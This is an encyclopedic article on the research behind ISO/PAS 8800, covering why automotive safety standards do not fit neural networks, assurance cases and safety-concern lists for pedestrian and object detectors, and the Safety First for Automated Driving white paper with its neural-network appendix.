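# Research precursors of ISO/PAS 8800: KI Absicherung, Safety First for Automated Driving and the first safety arguments for perception networks

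## Why car safety standards did not cover neural networks

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for companies that use artificial intelligence in safety-related vehicle functions. It was published in December 2024 and was the first ISO document devoted to the subject. Three bodies of work came before it: academic research on how to argue that a perception network is safe, the 2019 industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* with its ISO successor ISO/TR 4804, and the German research project KI Absicherung, which ran from July 2019 to June 2022. All three responded to the same practical difficulty, which was that engineers could not apply large parts of the car industry's detailed standard for safety-related software to a neural network.

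### A pedestrian detector and its mistakes

A perception function is the part of a driving system that turns camera, lidar or radar data into a description of the surroundings, for example by finding pedestrians in images from a camera behind the windscreen. Engineers now usually build it as a deep neural network (DNN), a many-layered model that learns its behaviour from data, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (for the first layer, the brightness of the pixels), multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces boxes around parts of the image, each with a score between 0 and 1 for "pedestrian". If the score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5, the rest of the system treats the box as containing a pedestrian.

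A training program, not an engineer, sets the network's weights. People first label many thousands of images by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The program then runs the images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the gap between output and label) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a network f with weights θ, and N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it searches for a θ that makes the average loss, (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), small. Engineers use a second set of labelled images to choose between versions of the network, and a third, held back until the end, to estimate how often it errs on new images. A state-of-the-art network may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a literature review and workshop study from Sweden.

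Because the test result is an average, a detector that finds 98% of the pedestrians in its test set may still do badly on people in wheelchairs at dusk if the set contains only three of them. Suppose the car meets such a person, the detector gives a score of 0.41, below the threshold, and the car does not brake. The camera took a sharp picture, the chip calculated correctly and the code has no bug. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a weakness that leads to a wrong output under certain conditions without any fault. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would have caught this pedestrian, but the detector would also mistake more shadows and advertising posters for people, and a car that brakes hard for a poster risks being hit from behind.

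### Two standards for two kinds of failure

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, meaning protection against hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis. For an emergency braking system, one hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. They rate how severe the outcome would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still control it. These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The engineers then set a safety goal to address the hazard and refine it step by step into hardware and software requirements. Part 6 of the standard lists methods for developing and checking the software, and recommends them more strongly as the ASIL rises.

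Car safety standards assume that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call this the safety assurance principle and note that it does not centre on measuring error rates. The principle suits programmed software, whose faults are human mistakes that other people can find. A neural network, however, will be wrong on some share of its inputs even if its developers have worked carefully.

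ISO 21448 deals with the missed wheelchair user more directly. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means protection against hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the function is not good enough for the situation or someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. But the draft available in 2018 addressed such limits in the hazard analysis, safety concept and testing of the vehicle. As Salay and Czarnecki observed, it had no counterpart to Part 6 of ISO 26262, so a team training a pedestrian detector could learn from it that the detector's weaknesses mattered but would find little on how to develop one.

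### Where the software methods break down

The clearest example is code review, in which a reviewer reads a colleague's program looking for faulty logic. In a DNN, the program is a short, generic routine for multiplying and adding. The network's ability to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post depends on its weights, which a reviewer sees only as numbers.

Structural coverage fails in a different way. Testers of ordinary software record which statements and branches their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide a bug. But a typical detector network executes nearly the same instructions for every picture, so one photograph of an empty road can bring statement coverage close to 100% without testing whether the network detects pedestrians.

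ISO 26262 also assumes traceability, meaning that engineers can completely specify what a component must do and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. But no one can write out completely what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but this description misses someone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a car. It also relies on "leg" and "head", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". A simpler requirement, such as a height under eight feet, rules out some objects but still admits dustbins. Training images do not replace a specification, because a specification covers every possible input and the images are a finite sample that is not guaranteed to be representative.

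Part 6 of the 2011 edition listed 83 software methods, including eight topics for coding guidelines, eight methods for verifying the design and implementation of software units, and three coverage metrics for unit tests. To quantify the problem, Salay and Czarnecki also judged which verification and testing methods an engineer could still use if the component had no specification, and which if nobody could interpret its inner workings. They gave "highly recommended" methods double weight and averaged the result over the four ASILs.

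| Condition | Share of verification methods still usable | Share of testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

The pedestrian detector both lacks a complete specification and is hard to interpret, so neither row describes it. Its scores can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, about a quarter for verification and half for testing. The figures come from two experts' reading of the standard and were not tested on a real project, so they are best treated as a rough measure of how much of Part 6 assumes a human programmer.

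Salay and Czarnecki proposed amending Part 6 to accommodate machine learning. Under their proposal, engineers must first identify the safety requirements they can fully specify and implement those in conventional code. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be fully specified, given suitable sensors, but "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot. For requirements of the second kind, developers would write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements on the training and test data. A partial specification may be an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a given way. Developers can test an invariant without defining what a pedestrian is. For example, if F is the classifier and g shifts an image one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I) must hold for every image I.

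Practitioners had reached a similar view of the standard. Borg and colleagues report on six workshops in SMILE, a joint project of the Swedish research institute RISE with AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and two engineering firms, and conclude that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". Participants kept returning to robustness, which has a technical definition but which they usually took to mean "something you can trust". For example, they wanted an animal detector to avoid both missed animals and false alarms in rain, dusk or sun glare. Borg and colleagues saw a need for research on how to specify an acceptable level of robustness. The discussions also raised problems that were not apparent from the standard. A truck's camera sits higher than a car's, for instance, and the truck makers could not say how far they might reuse images taken from cars.

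Workshop participants also stressed that safety is a property of the whole vehicle. One remedy the paper recommends is a safety cage, a simple conventional monitor that watches the sensor input and triggers a safe reaction, such as an emergency stop, when the complex function is about to leave its safe range. Developers could then apply the strict methods of ISO 26262 to the cage. The evidence is more relevant than rigorous, since the participants came from one country's industry and the paper concedes that this part of the study was ad hoc and hard to replicate.

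### The assurance case

If a checklist of methods cannot establish that the detector is safe, its developers have to make the argument themselves. They do this in an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. ISO 26262 already required a safety case, but that case could largely document that the team had followed the prescribed steps with enough rigour. A safety case for a DNN can rely less on that record and has to explain more fully why the evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe.

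Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that links claims to sub-claims, assumptions and evidence. For the pedestrian detector, with invented figures, a small piece might run as follows:

- **Claim:** the detector is acceptably safe as part of the emergency braking system, within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is meant for. Here these are city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, and daylight or dusk.
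- **Sub-claim:** it finds at least 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres.
- **Evidence:** a test report on 20,000 labelled images that a separate team collected.

The diagram shows a gap that would be easy to miss in the report alone. The sub-claim is about streets, but its evidence comes from 20,000 images, so the argument also needs a claim, with its own evidence, that the images represent the streets. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) presents Assurance 2.0, a newer approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, as an alternative to GSN. Assurance 2.0 also includes "defeaters", which are explicit reasons to doubt a step in the argument, such as the test set having only three wheelchair users.

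### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) also centres on the assurance argument. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for a standard to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptable. The document therefore focuses on principles that each project can use to build its own argument.

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is quicker to produce than a full International Standard, and more provisional. ISO uses it to meet an urgent need and gather experience, and must convert or withdraw it within six years. ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project on 10 September 2021 under ISO/TC 22/SC 32, the committee for electrical and electronic components in road vehicles. The committee's working group 14, "Safety and Artificial Intelligence", was responsible for the project. A profile on the jobs site AcademicJobs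 describes the safety researcher Simon Burton as the group's convenor and leader of the work on the PAS, but this is a weak source.

The scope takes in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to ISO's abstract, the document addresses dangerous behaviour that stems from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. It concentrates on machine learning but does not go into the details of particular methods, and the abstract gives deep neural networks as an example of what it leaves out. Nor does it stop at perception. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under the PAS although ISO 21448 does not apply to it. After five clauses on scope, terms and conformity, the main text runs:

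| Clause | What developers do under it |
|---|---|
| 6. Context and basic concepts | Fit the AI system into the safety engineering of the vehicle and trace errors from cause to effect. |
| 7. AI safety management | Organise the work along a reference life cycle that allows for repeated rounds of development. |
| 8. Assurance arguments | Build the safety argument from several categories of evidence and evaluate it. |
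| 9. AI safety requirements | Turn the requirements that the vehicle places on the AI system into more precise ones. |
| 10. Technologies and measures | Justify the choice of AI technology and add measures against its errors. |
| 11. Data | Specify, analyse, check and maintain the datasets. |
| 12. Verification and validation | Test the AI components, then the integrated system, against the requirements. |
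| 13. Safety analysis | Look for insufficiencies that could violate a safety requirement, and for their causes. |
| 14. Operation | Collect field data, re-evaluate the argument periodically and retrain where necessary. |
| 15. Frameworks and tools | Show that the software used to build the model deserves confidence. |

An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 contains a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki had done a similar analysis six years earlier, but this does not establish that the committee drew on their work.

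*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the clauses for a camera that detects stop signs. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The developers use this limit, the frame rate and the braking distance to derive a requirement that the network correctly detect the sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and position errors. The developers combine all three into one test score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and sign damage. They then derive requirements on the data. The roughly 52,000 images come from German roads, so the team removes signs that do not occur in Britain, and it adds synthetic rain because heavy rain is scarce. People not involved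 in development assemble the verification images, and the chosen network maintains the required 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

The method is meant to open each link in that chain to inspection, and the first link is the weakest. Hawkins doesn't state how many misses are permissible or how that number leads to the figure of 95% of frames. Successive frames also show nearly the same picture, so a network that misses a sign once is likely to miss it several times in a row. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects more generally that the PAS assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not happened for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions (level 3 automation). *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in both the PAS and ISO 21448 incomplete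 for large language models in vehicles.

ISO decided to revise ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 February 2026, according to its catalogue entry. The committee first planned a two-part PAS but abandoned it. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) covers general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to refine these requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. The new series appears to be the successor to the PAS, judging by its number, committee and scope, but in spring 2026 the catalogue entry for the PAS still linked only to the abandoned pair. Both projects are at stage 20.00, meaning the committee has taken up the work but has not yet put a draft to the vote. Working group 14 has also begun two supporting technical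 reports, one on applying the current PAS to automotive use cases and the other on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles.

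## Academic arguments for the safety of a perception network

Simon Burton and Lydia Gauerhof, safety researchers at the car supplier Bosch, developed GSN arguments for perception networks in several papers between 2017 and 2019. They built these arguments around the causes of a network's errors.

### From the top claim to the evidence

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) uses the example of a network that finds objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid collisions. The paper's top claim is that the remaining risk from the network's functional insufficiencies is acceptable. Judging that claim requires knowing what the car needs from the network, so the paper attaches performance requirements to it. The network must locate people from a distance X1, with a sideways accuracy X2, and stay below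 a rate X3 of missed people and a rate X4 of false alarms. The paper leaves these values open because they depend on the car's speed and on what its other sensors can detect. It also records assumptions, for example that the camera's resolution is high enough to show a person 100 metres away. The requirements and assumptions form a kind of contract, under which the network must deliver the stated performance as long as the assumptions hold.

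One level down, the argument divides the top claim by cause of error:

- The training data reflect the conditions in which the car will drive.
- The detector still works when those conditions change over time.
- It behaves consistently across critical situations, so that a tiny change to an image does not reverse the result.
- It tolerates differences between the computers used for training and the one in the car.
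- It tolerates changes to the rest of the vehicle, such as a camera mounted at a different height.

Evidence forms the lowest level of the argument. For the claim about training data, it could include the amount of data, a check that known critical scenarios appear in it, and a systematic search for unknown ones. Other possible evidence includes heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a result, estimates of the network's uncertainty, and tests. Every sub-claim needs more than one kind of evidence. The paper offers a structure rather than a finished safety case, so it names types of evidence without supplying results. *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving* (Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, 2018) then presented a GSN safety case specifically for pedestrian detection. One of the problems that case has to address is the lack of a complete specification.

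An argument of this kind can have evidence in every box of its diagram and still rest on poor tests. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) therefore mark six places in the diagram where a sceptical assessor would ask for more justification, and require a separate "confidence argument" at each. Two concern the vehicle: whether the assumptions are valid, and whether the performance required of the network is enough to make the car safe. The other four concern the training process, the training data, the test data and the step from test results to the performance claim.

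They express that last step in a formula, where A stands for the assumptions, G for the guarantees and p for the required performance. The safety case requires P(G | A) > p, meaning that whenever the assumptions hold, the network meets its guarantees with a probability above p. A test measures only the share of passed cases, E(S), in a finite sample S. The developers set a target t and infer from E(S) > t that P(G | A) > p. To justify this inference, they have to show that the sample can expose faults and represents the real inputs, that the test measure tracks performance on the road, and that the result extends to conditions nobody has thought of.

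In a small experiment, Burton and colleagues trained a network on CityPersons, a public set of street images, and searched its layers for feature maps (intermediate images that one layer passes to the next) that respond to the lower half of the body. They then covered the lower half of each detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images from Munich. Ten feature maps were active in 80 to 85% of cases when the legs were visible, but in only 5 to 25% when they were covered. A detector that depends on legs could score well on a test set full of unobstructed pedestrians and then miss someone behind a parked car. The experiment doesn't establish how large this danger is, because the researchers had picked the feature maps for their response to legs, which made some drop inevitable, and they reported activations rather than missed pedestrians.

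They conclude that existing evaluation methods provide evidence "of only limited value" for a safety case. They consider mathematical proofs of robustness little better, because such a proof holds only in the neighbourhood of the images chosen for it. In a later blog post, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton writes that a perfect argument will never be possible at design time and that developers must keep monitoring performance in the field.

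### From claims to weaknesses

A team that works down from a top claim can easily overlook a way for a network to fail, so four other Bosch engineers started from the failures. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine safety concerns, defined as underlying issues that may harm the safety of a system, and matches each to possible remedies. In the case of the wheelchair user at dusk, the concern is unrepresentative data, which leaves the network poor at detecting wheelchair users. The crossing is the "triggering event" that turns this insufficiency into a wrong output. Some concerns, like the incomprehensibility of the network, mainly make safety hard to assess. The KI Absicherung project, which funded part of this work, also used the concerns to structure its safety argument.

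Unreliable confidence values are a good example. A detector should give a low score when it is likely to be wrong, so that the car can rely more on radar, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. But the usual training method tends to produce scores that are too high, and networks with the common ReLU activation function can give arbitrarily high scores to inputs far from the training data. The detector might then classify an overturned lorry as open road with a score of 0.99, and the car would not switch to relying on its radar. Willers and colleagues suggest correcting the scores after training, or running the network several times with random parts switched off and treating disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. Engineers can check the result by grouping outputs with similar scores. If the scores in a group average 0.9 but only 70% of its outputs are correct, the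 calibration error for that group is 0.2. The overall error depends heavily on the number of groups, so it is still an open question how to show that confidence values are reliable enough for driving.

Another concern is brittleness. A network learns correlations between pixels and labels, so a change that means nothing to a person can alter its output completely. Rain or sensor noise can cause such a change, and so can an attacker with a sticker. The attacker doesn't need to hack any car, and the same sticker may work on every vehicle that passes. The proposed remedy begins with a threat model, a statement of what attackers could plausibly do. Developers can then use adversarial training, in which the training program searches for the most damaging change to each image and trains the network to give the right answer despite it. This search may miss the worst change. Another method gives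 guaranteed bounds but takes much longer to train. Researchers had also broken several earlier defences soon after publication.

Poor separation of training and test data makes a detector look better than it is. If one video frame goes into training and the nearly identical next one into the test set, the test partly measures what the network has memorized. If developers also keep adjusting the network until it passes, they fit it to the test data as well. The car that goes on sale will then miss more pedestrians than its test results indicated, particularly in streets that nobody filmed. The remedy, which takes fairly little effort, is to write rules that keep each video sequence in one dataset and require test recordings from other days and places, and to review whether the team followed them.

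Willers and colleagues do not specify when a concern is sufficiently under control. Many remedies yield a number, but often no analysis can determine what value is safe. They wanted standardisation work to set suitable thresholds.

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) proposes a scheme for highly automated driving (HAD) that links each insufficiency of a perception network to safety mechanisms and evaluation metrics. The five insufficiencies are lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. A safety mechanism is any analysis or change, at some stage of development, that reduces an insufficiency, and the metrics show whether it worked. Overconfidence, for example, falls under lack of plausibility. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single parameter after training,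 could reduce it, and the calibration error could measure the improvement.

The scheme also accommodates choices that machine learning developers would ordinarily consider mistakes. For example, a developer might penalise errors on pedestrians in the car's path more heavily during training, even if this lowers the benchmark score. However, Sämann and colleagues left the concrete links between insufficiencies, mechanisms and metrics to future work, so the scheme shows where a remedy belongs but does not establish that the remedy works.

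*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, 2020) places the weaknesses within an assurance case. It identifies four insufficiencies, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024): black-box nature, simple performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. The 2020 paper derives safety requirements from these and asks for evidence that developers can detect and measure each weakness, and that they have prevented or mitigated it. For the detector that relied on legs, a heat map study would be evidence that developers can detect the weakness, and retraining with partly hidden pedestrians, followed by a new test, would be evidence of mitigation.

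### Why average accuracy is weak evidence

The last of the nine concerns is that common performance metrics do not measure safety. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them within the car's braking distance, and two detectors each miss 50 people. Both have a recall of 95%, even if one misses only pedestrians within braking distance and the other misses only pedestrians beyond it.

| | Missed within braking distance | Missed further away | Found overall | Found within braking distance |
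|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 95% | 100% |
| Detector B | 50 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 95% | 50% |

Both detectors score 95%, yet B misses half of the people the car might hit. Willers and colleagues discuss only harmless errors. They point out that a car travelling at 30 km/h does not need to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away, and infer that standard metrics make a network look less safe than it is. Detector B shows that these metrics can also make a network look safer than it is. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof (2024) observes that a function with lower average performance may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. A third detector that missed 200 distant people and nobody nearby would score only 80%, but would still be a better choice than B for emergency braking.

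Willers and colleagues recommend metrics that count safety-relevant objects and account for time. A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, can compensate for a detection missed in a single frame, but misses in several consecutive frames are much more serious.

### Connecting the detector to the car

Which perception errors matter and how many are tolerable depend on the vehicle. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues object that existing safety cases do not work this out. They cite a template by Robin Bloomfield and colleagues that includes a sample claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that one component, a detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. Salay and colleagues also describe Burton and Gauerhof's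 2017 argument as remaining at a high level.

Their alternative is a GSN template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts with an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among dangerous scenarios like a budget. Within each scenario, the risk is a product of three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(dangerous series of errors | scenario) × P(crash | both)

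In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a network that detects objects in lidar data ten times a second. Salay and colleagues calculate from physics and simulation that a crash becomes unavoidable if the car stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, at the worst moment. The tracker keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames.

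They then measured misses on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe. The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. If misses are independent of one another, the chance of 14 or more in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. Weighting these chances by how often each kind of scene occurs gives about 1 in 10,000 approaches. With a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as assumed in the example, the limit is one crash in roughly 5,000 kilometres.

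That is far too many for a car on public roads, though the estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how often the scenario occurs and how often it ends in a crash. The calculation is still useful because it shows a team that it needs to collect more crowded scenes. These account for nearly nine-tenths of the estimated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher error rate.

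The assumption of independence is much less cautious. Misses tend to come in runs, as with Hawkins's stop signs. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this for oddly shaped vehicles and suggest a separate formula for them, but leave it for later work. If the 6.7% consisted entirely of vehicles the detector never recognises, the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be 6.7% per approach, almost 6,000 times the figure for ordinary scenes.

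### Checking the argument with logic

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) instead object, in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, that a GSN diagram can look convincing even when its conclusion does not follow. Burton's own 2017 paper is among those they fault for lacking a sound logical connection between low-level claims and high-level goals.

Cheng and colleagues use the example of the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. Developers usually score a box by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. A slightly small box can score well even if it leaves out an arm, and the car may then assume that the road there is free. A box that is much too large scores badly, but a car that stays out of it cannot hit the person. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only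 if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one. They measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to meet this condition, then enlarge every later box by the largest factors they found. In their illustration, the factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height.

The first version of the safety argument has two supporting claims: the training data faithfully represent the ODD, and the enlarged boxes always cover the labels in those data. These are meant to show that the enlarged boxes will cover pedestrians on the road. When the researchers translated the argument into formal logic for a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, they could not derive this conclusion because two claims were missing. One was that the labels fully cover the pedestrians. If an annotator leaves a foot out of the label, a box can cover the label but not the foot.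 The other was the mathematical rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C, which nobody had written down because it was so obvious. With both added, the proof succeeded.

The missing claim about labels also undermines a common way of quantifying confidence in an argument. Some researchers assign a confidence value to each piece of evidence and combine the values using Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for weighing evidence. If they had 100% confidence in both original claims, they could calculate 100% confidence in the conclusion, even though it does not follow from those claims. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the combined value is at best an upper bound.

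For simplicity, the proof assumes that whatever holds for the network on the training data also holds everywhere in the ODD. This is an extremely strong premise, and no real dataset justifies it. Enlarging the bounding boxes is also a limited remedy. It does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether, and boxes with more than twice the area will make the car brake for people who are not in its way. The checking is still useful for real projects, because it exposed an unstated assumption in an argument with only two supporting claims.

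### How the list of weaknesses changed

Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original list, expanded the nine concerns to fourteen after feedback from other specialists. They also grouped the concerns by source so that different teams in a company can see which ones they are responsible for.

| Source | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | The ODD is impossible to specify in full; the data do not cover it sufficiently; the world changes over time |
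| Data preparation | Leakage between datasets; poor labels; biases; mismatch between development data and the data met in operation |
| The network | Side effects of design and training choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; metrics that ignore safety; unknown behaviour in rare cases |

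Six concerns stayed essentially the same. The concern about unrepresentative data became four, partly because the remedies differ. A company can choose its recording camera, for example, but cannot stop electric scooters from appearing on the streets. Two concerns are new. The first is about training choices, which developers should now justify; the 2020 list had treated training as a black box. Adversarial training, for instance, can make a network less brittle but reduce its performance on ordinary images. The second is the mismatch between what engineers intend, what they specify and what the trained network does.

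Abrecht and colleagues state that the safety concerns had already inspired upcoming standards such as ISO/PAS 8800. This is direct testimony of a link, but it comes from the concept's originators, who do not identify any passage in the standard that drew on it.

The older list of five insufficiencies is also still in use. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, chose Sämann and colleagues' list over the properties named in ISO/PAS 8800, which they considered too broad for perception. They examined each insufficiency twice, first with the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and then with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They rated poor generalisation and poor robustness as high security risks. An attacker could exploit poor robustness with a sticker or by adding manipulated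 images to the training data. They rated implausible outputs fairly low as a safety hazard, partly because a driver might regain control in time, but higher as a security risk, because an attacker could provoke them. They based all the ratings on their own judgement, without accident data or a wider panel of experts, and considered only cameras.

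## Safety First for Automated Driving and ISO/TR 4804

While Burton, Gauerhof and other researchers were working out how to argue that a perception network is safe, eleven companies wrote *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint guide to developing the cars that would contain one. The companies were the car makers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen, the suppliers Aptiv and Continental, the chip makers Infineon and Intel, the map company HERE and the Chinese technology company Baidu. The white paper appeared on 2 July 2019. It has 157 pages and had 60 contributors, according to the consortium's slides of the same title (2019).

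"Safety First for Automated Driving" covers level 3 automation, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request, and level 4, where the car must reach a safe state without help. It uses four examples throughout: a traffic jam pilot for up to 60 km/h, a highway pilot for up to 130 km/h, an urban pilot and a car park pilot.

Wood and colleagues describe the white paper as a summary of widely known methods and a contribution to later standards. They say it sets no minimum or maximum requirements and that each company may deviate from it. Lanyi and Syguda (2019) presented its content for Continental at a workshop in Budapest in September 2019, in a talk also called *Safety First for Automated Driving*. They described it as a minimum basis shared by the partners and added that a complete safety case for a real product always needs further measures specific to its ODD.

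### From a risk balance to a design

Wood and colleagues start from the goal of a positive risk balance, which means that automated driving causes less harm overall than average human driving. They took this goal from the ethics commission that advised the German transport ministry in 2017. Because the balance is a sum over all situations, they accept that an automated car may do slightly worse than a human driver in rare scenarios if it does better overall. For example, if human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain roads and automated cars would kill 60, the balance is positive even if human drivers would have spared ten of those 60.

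The safety target also depends on which human drivers the car is compared with. According to the consortium's slides, average performance differs between Europe, the US and China, and varies with road type, weather and the driver's age. The white paper gives 228 million km between fatal crashes in the US and 661 million km on the German Autobahn, so a highway pilot that matched the US figure would have almost three times as many fatal crashes per kilometre as human drivers on the Autobahn. Wood and colleagues partly address this by comparing car and driver within the same ODD. But an average still includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is easier to match than the performance of a sober, attentive driver.

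Twelve principles, drawn mainly from public authorities and consumer bodies, set out what the goal requires of the car. Three of them matter most for perception. The car must recognise the limits of its ODD and react to them, it must compensate or move to a safe state when a component becomes unreliable, and its developers must use verification and validation to show that it meets its safety goals. Wood and colleagues use the principles and existing safety standards to derive thirteen capabilities, such as perceiving relevant objects nearby and detecting that normal performance is no longer available. They assign these to sensors, monitors and other elements, which they connect in a generic architecture.

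For example, if poor visibility weakens the highway pilot's sensors, a monitor detects the loss and the car slows to 80 km/h or less. This works only if the car can detect that its perception has worsened. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian while reporting high confidence gives no sign of a problem. Wood and colleagues cover DNNs in a separate appendix.

### Appendix B: four steps for a neural network

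Appendix B cites Salay and Czarnecki for the point that safety standards do not consider the specifics of machine learning. Peter Schlicht of Volkswagen worked on the white paper and co-wrote Sämann and colleagues' scheme the following year.

The appendix follows a 3D object detector through development. The detector takes camera images, lidar point clouds or both, and returns a box for each object with its position, dimensions, class and confidence.

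In the **Define** step, the team decides which objects the detector must find, in which lanes and weather, how often, and on what hardware. It also chooses performance measures that reflect the safety goals, including robustness to disturbed images and performance on new data within the ODD. Wood and colleagues pose the required detection rate as a question for the developers and suggest no value.

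In the **Specify** step, the team then plans the data and the network. A network will do badly at separating "child" and "adult" as classes, but a class as broad as "dynamic object" gives the rest of the car too little information to react properly. The team must also decide whether a person on a Segway is a pedestrian or a cyclist, because the network will learn inconsistent behaviour from inconsistent labels. Synthetic images may fill gaps in the data, but most of the images should be real.

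Wood and colleagues recommend a uniformly distributed dataset, with attributes such as lighting and weather considered separately within each class. This gives the network enough examples of pedestrians at night to learn from. They also want the data to be highly representative, but the two aims conflict in testing. If half the test pedestrians appear at night but only a tenth of those on the road do, the average miss rate in the test differs from the rate on the road. The developers would have to reweight the results, a step the appendix does not spell out.

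The design also includes safeguards around the network. Observers are software components that check, for instance, whether a detected car is an impossible size or an image differs greatly from the training data. Uncertainty estimates can serve a similar purpose. In a "doer/checker" arrangement, a second function takes over when the network's output leaves a region defined as safe.

**Develop and evaluate.** Engineers train the network, look for failures, add more examples of the failed cases to the training data and train again. The usual loss function may not single out dangerous errors, so Wood and colleagues suggest adding terms for safety requirements. They also warn about compression, in which engineers remove less important weights or store weights with fewer digits so that the network fits the car's computer. Compression can considerably change robustness, so good results from before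 compression may not hold for the version in the car.

**Deploy and monitor.** The team watches the detector in use and decides when to change it.

Each step produces safety artifacts, the documents, datasets and reports that later serve as evidence in the assurance case:

| Step | Safety artifacts for the object detector |
|---|---|
| Define | Specifications for the dataset, the labels, the network's requirements (including the ODD) and the performance measures |
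| Specify | Refined dataset and label specifications; label quality report; labelled data split for training, validation and testing; report on dataset measures; scripts; architecture specification; code and purpose of observers and uncertainty estimates; report on further safety mechanisms |
| Develop and evaluate | Refined labelled dataset; chosen training settings; record of the training run; interim validation and test report; code and evaluation of observers; chosen compression methods |
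| Deploy and monitor | Monitoring of performance measures, rare cases and shifts in the input data |

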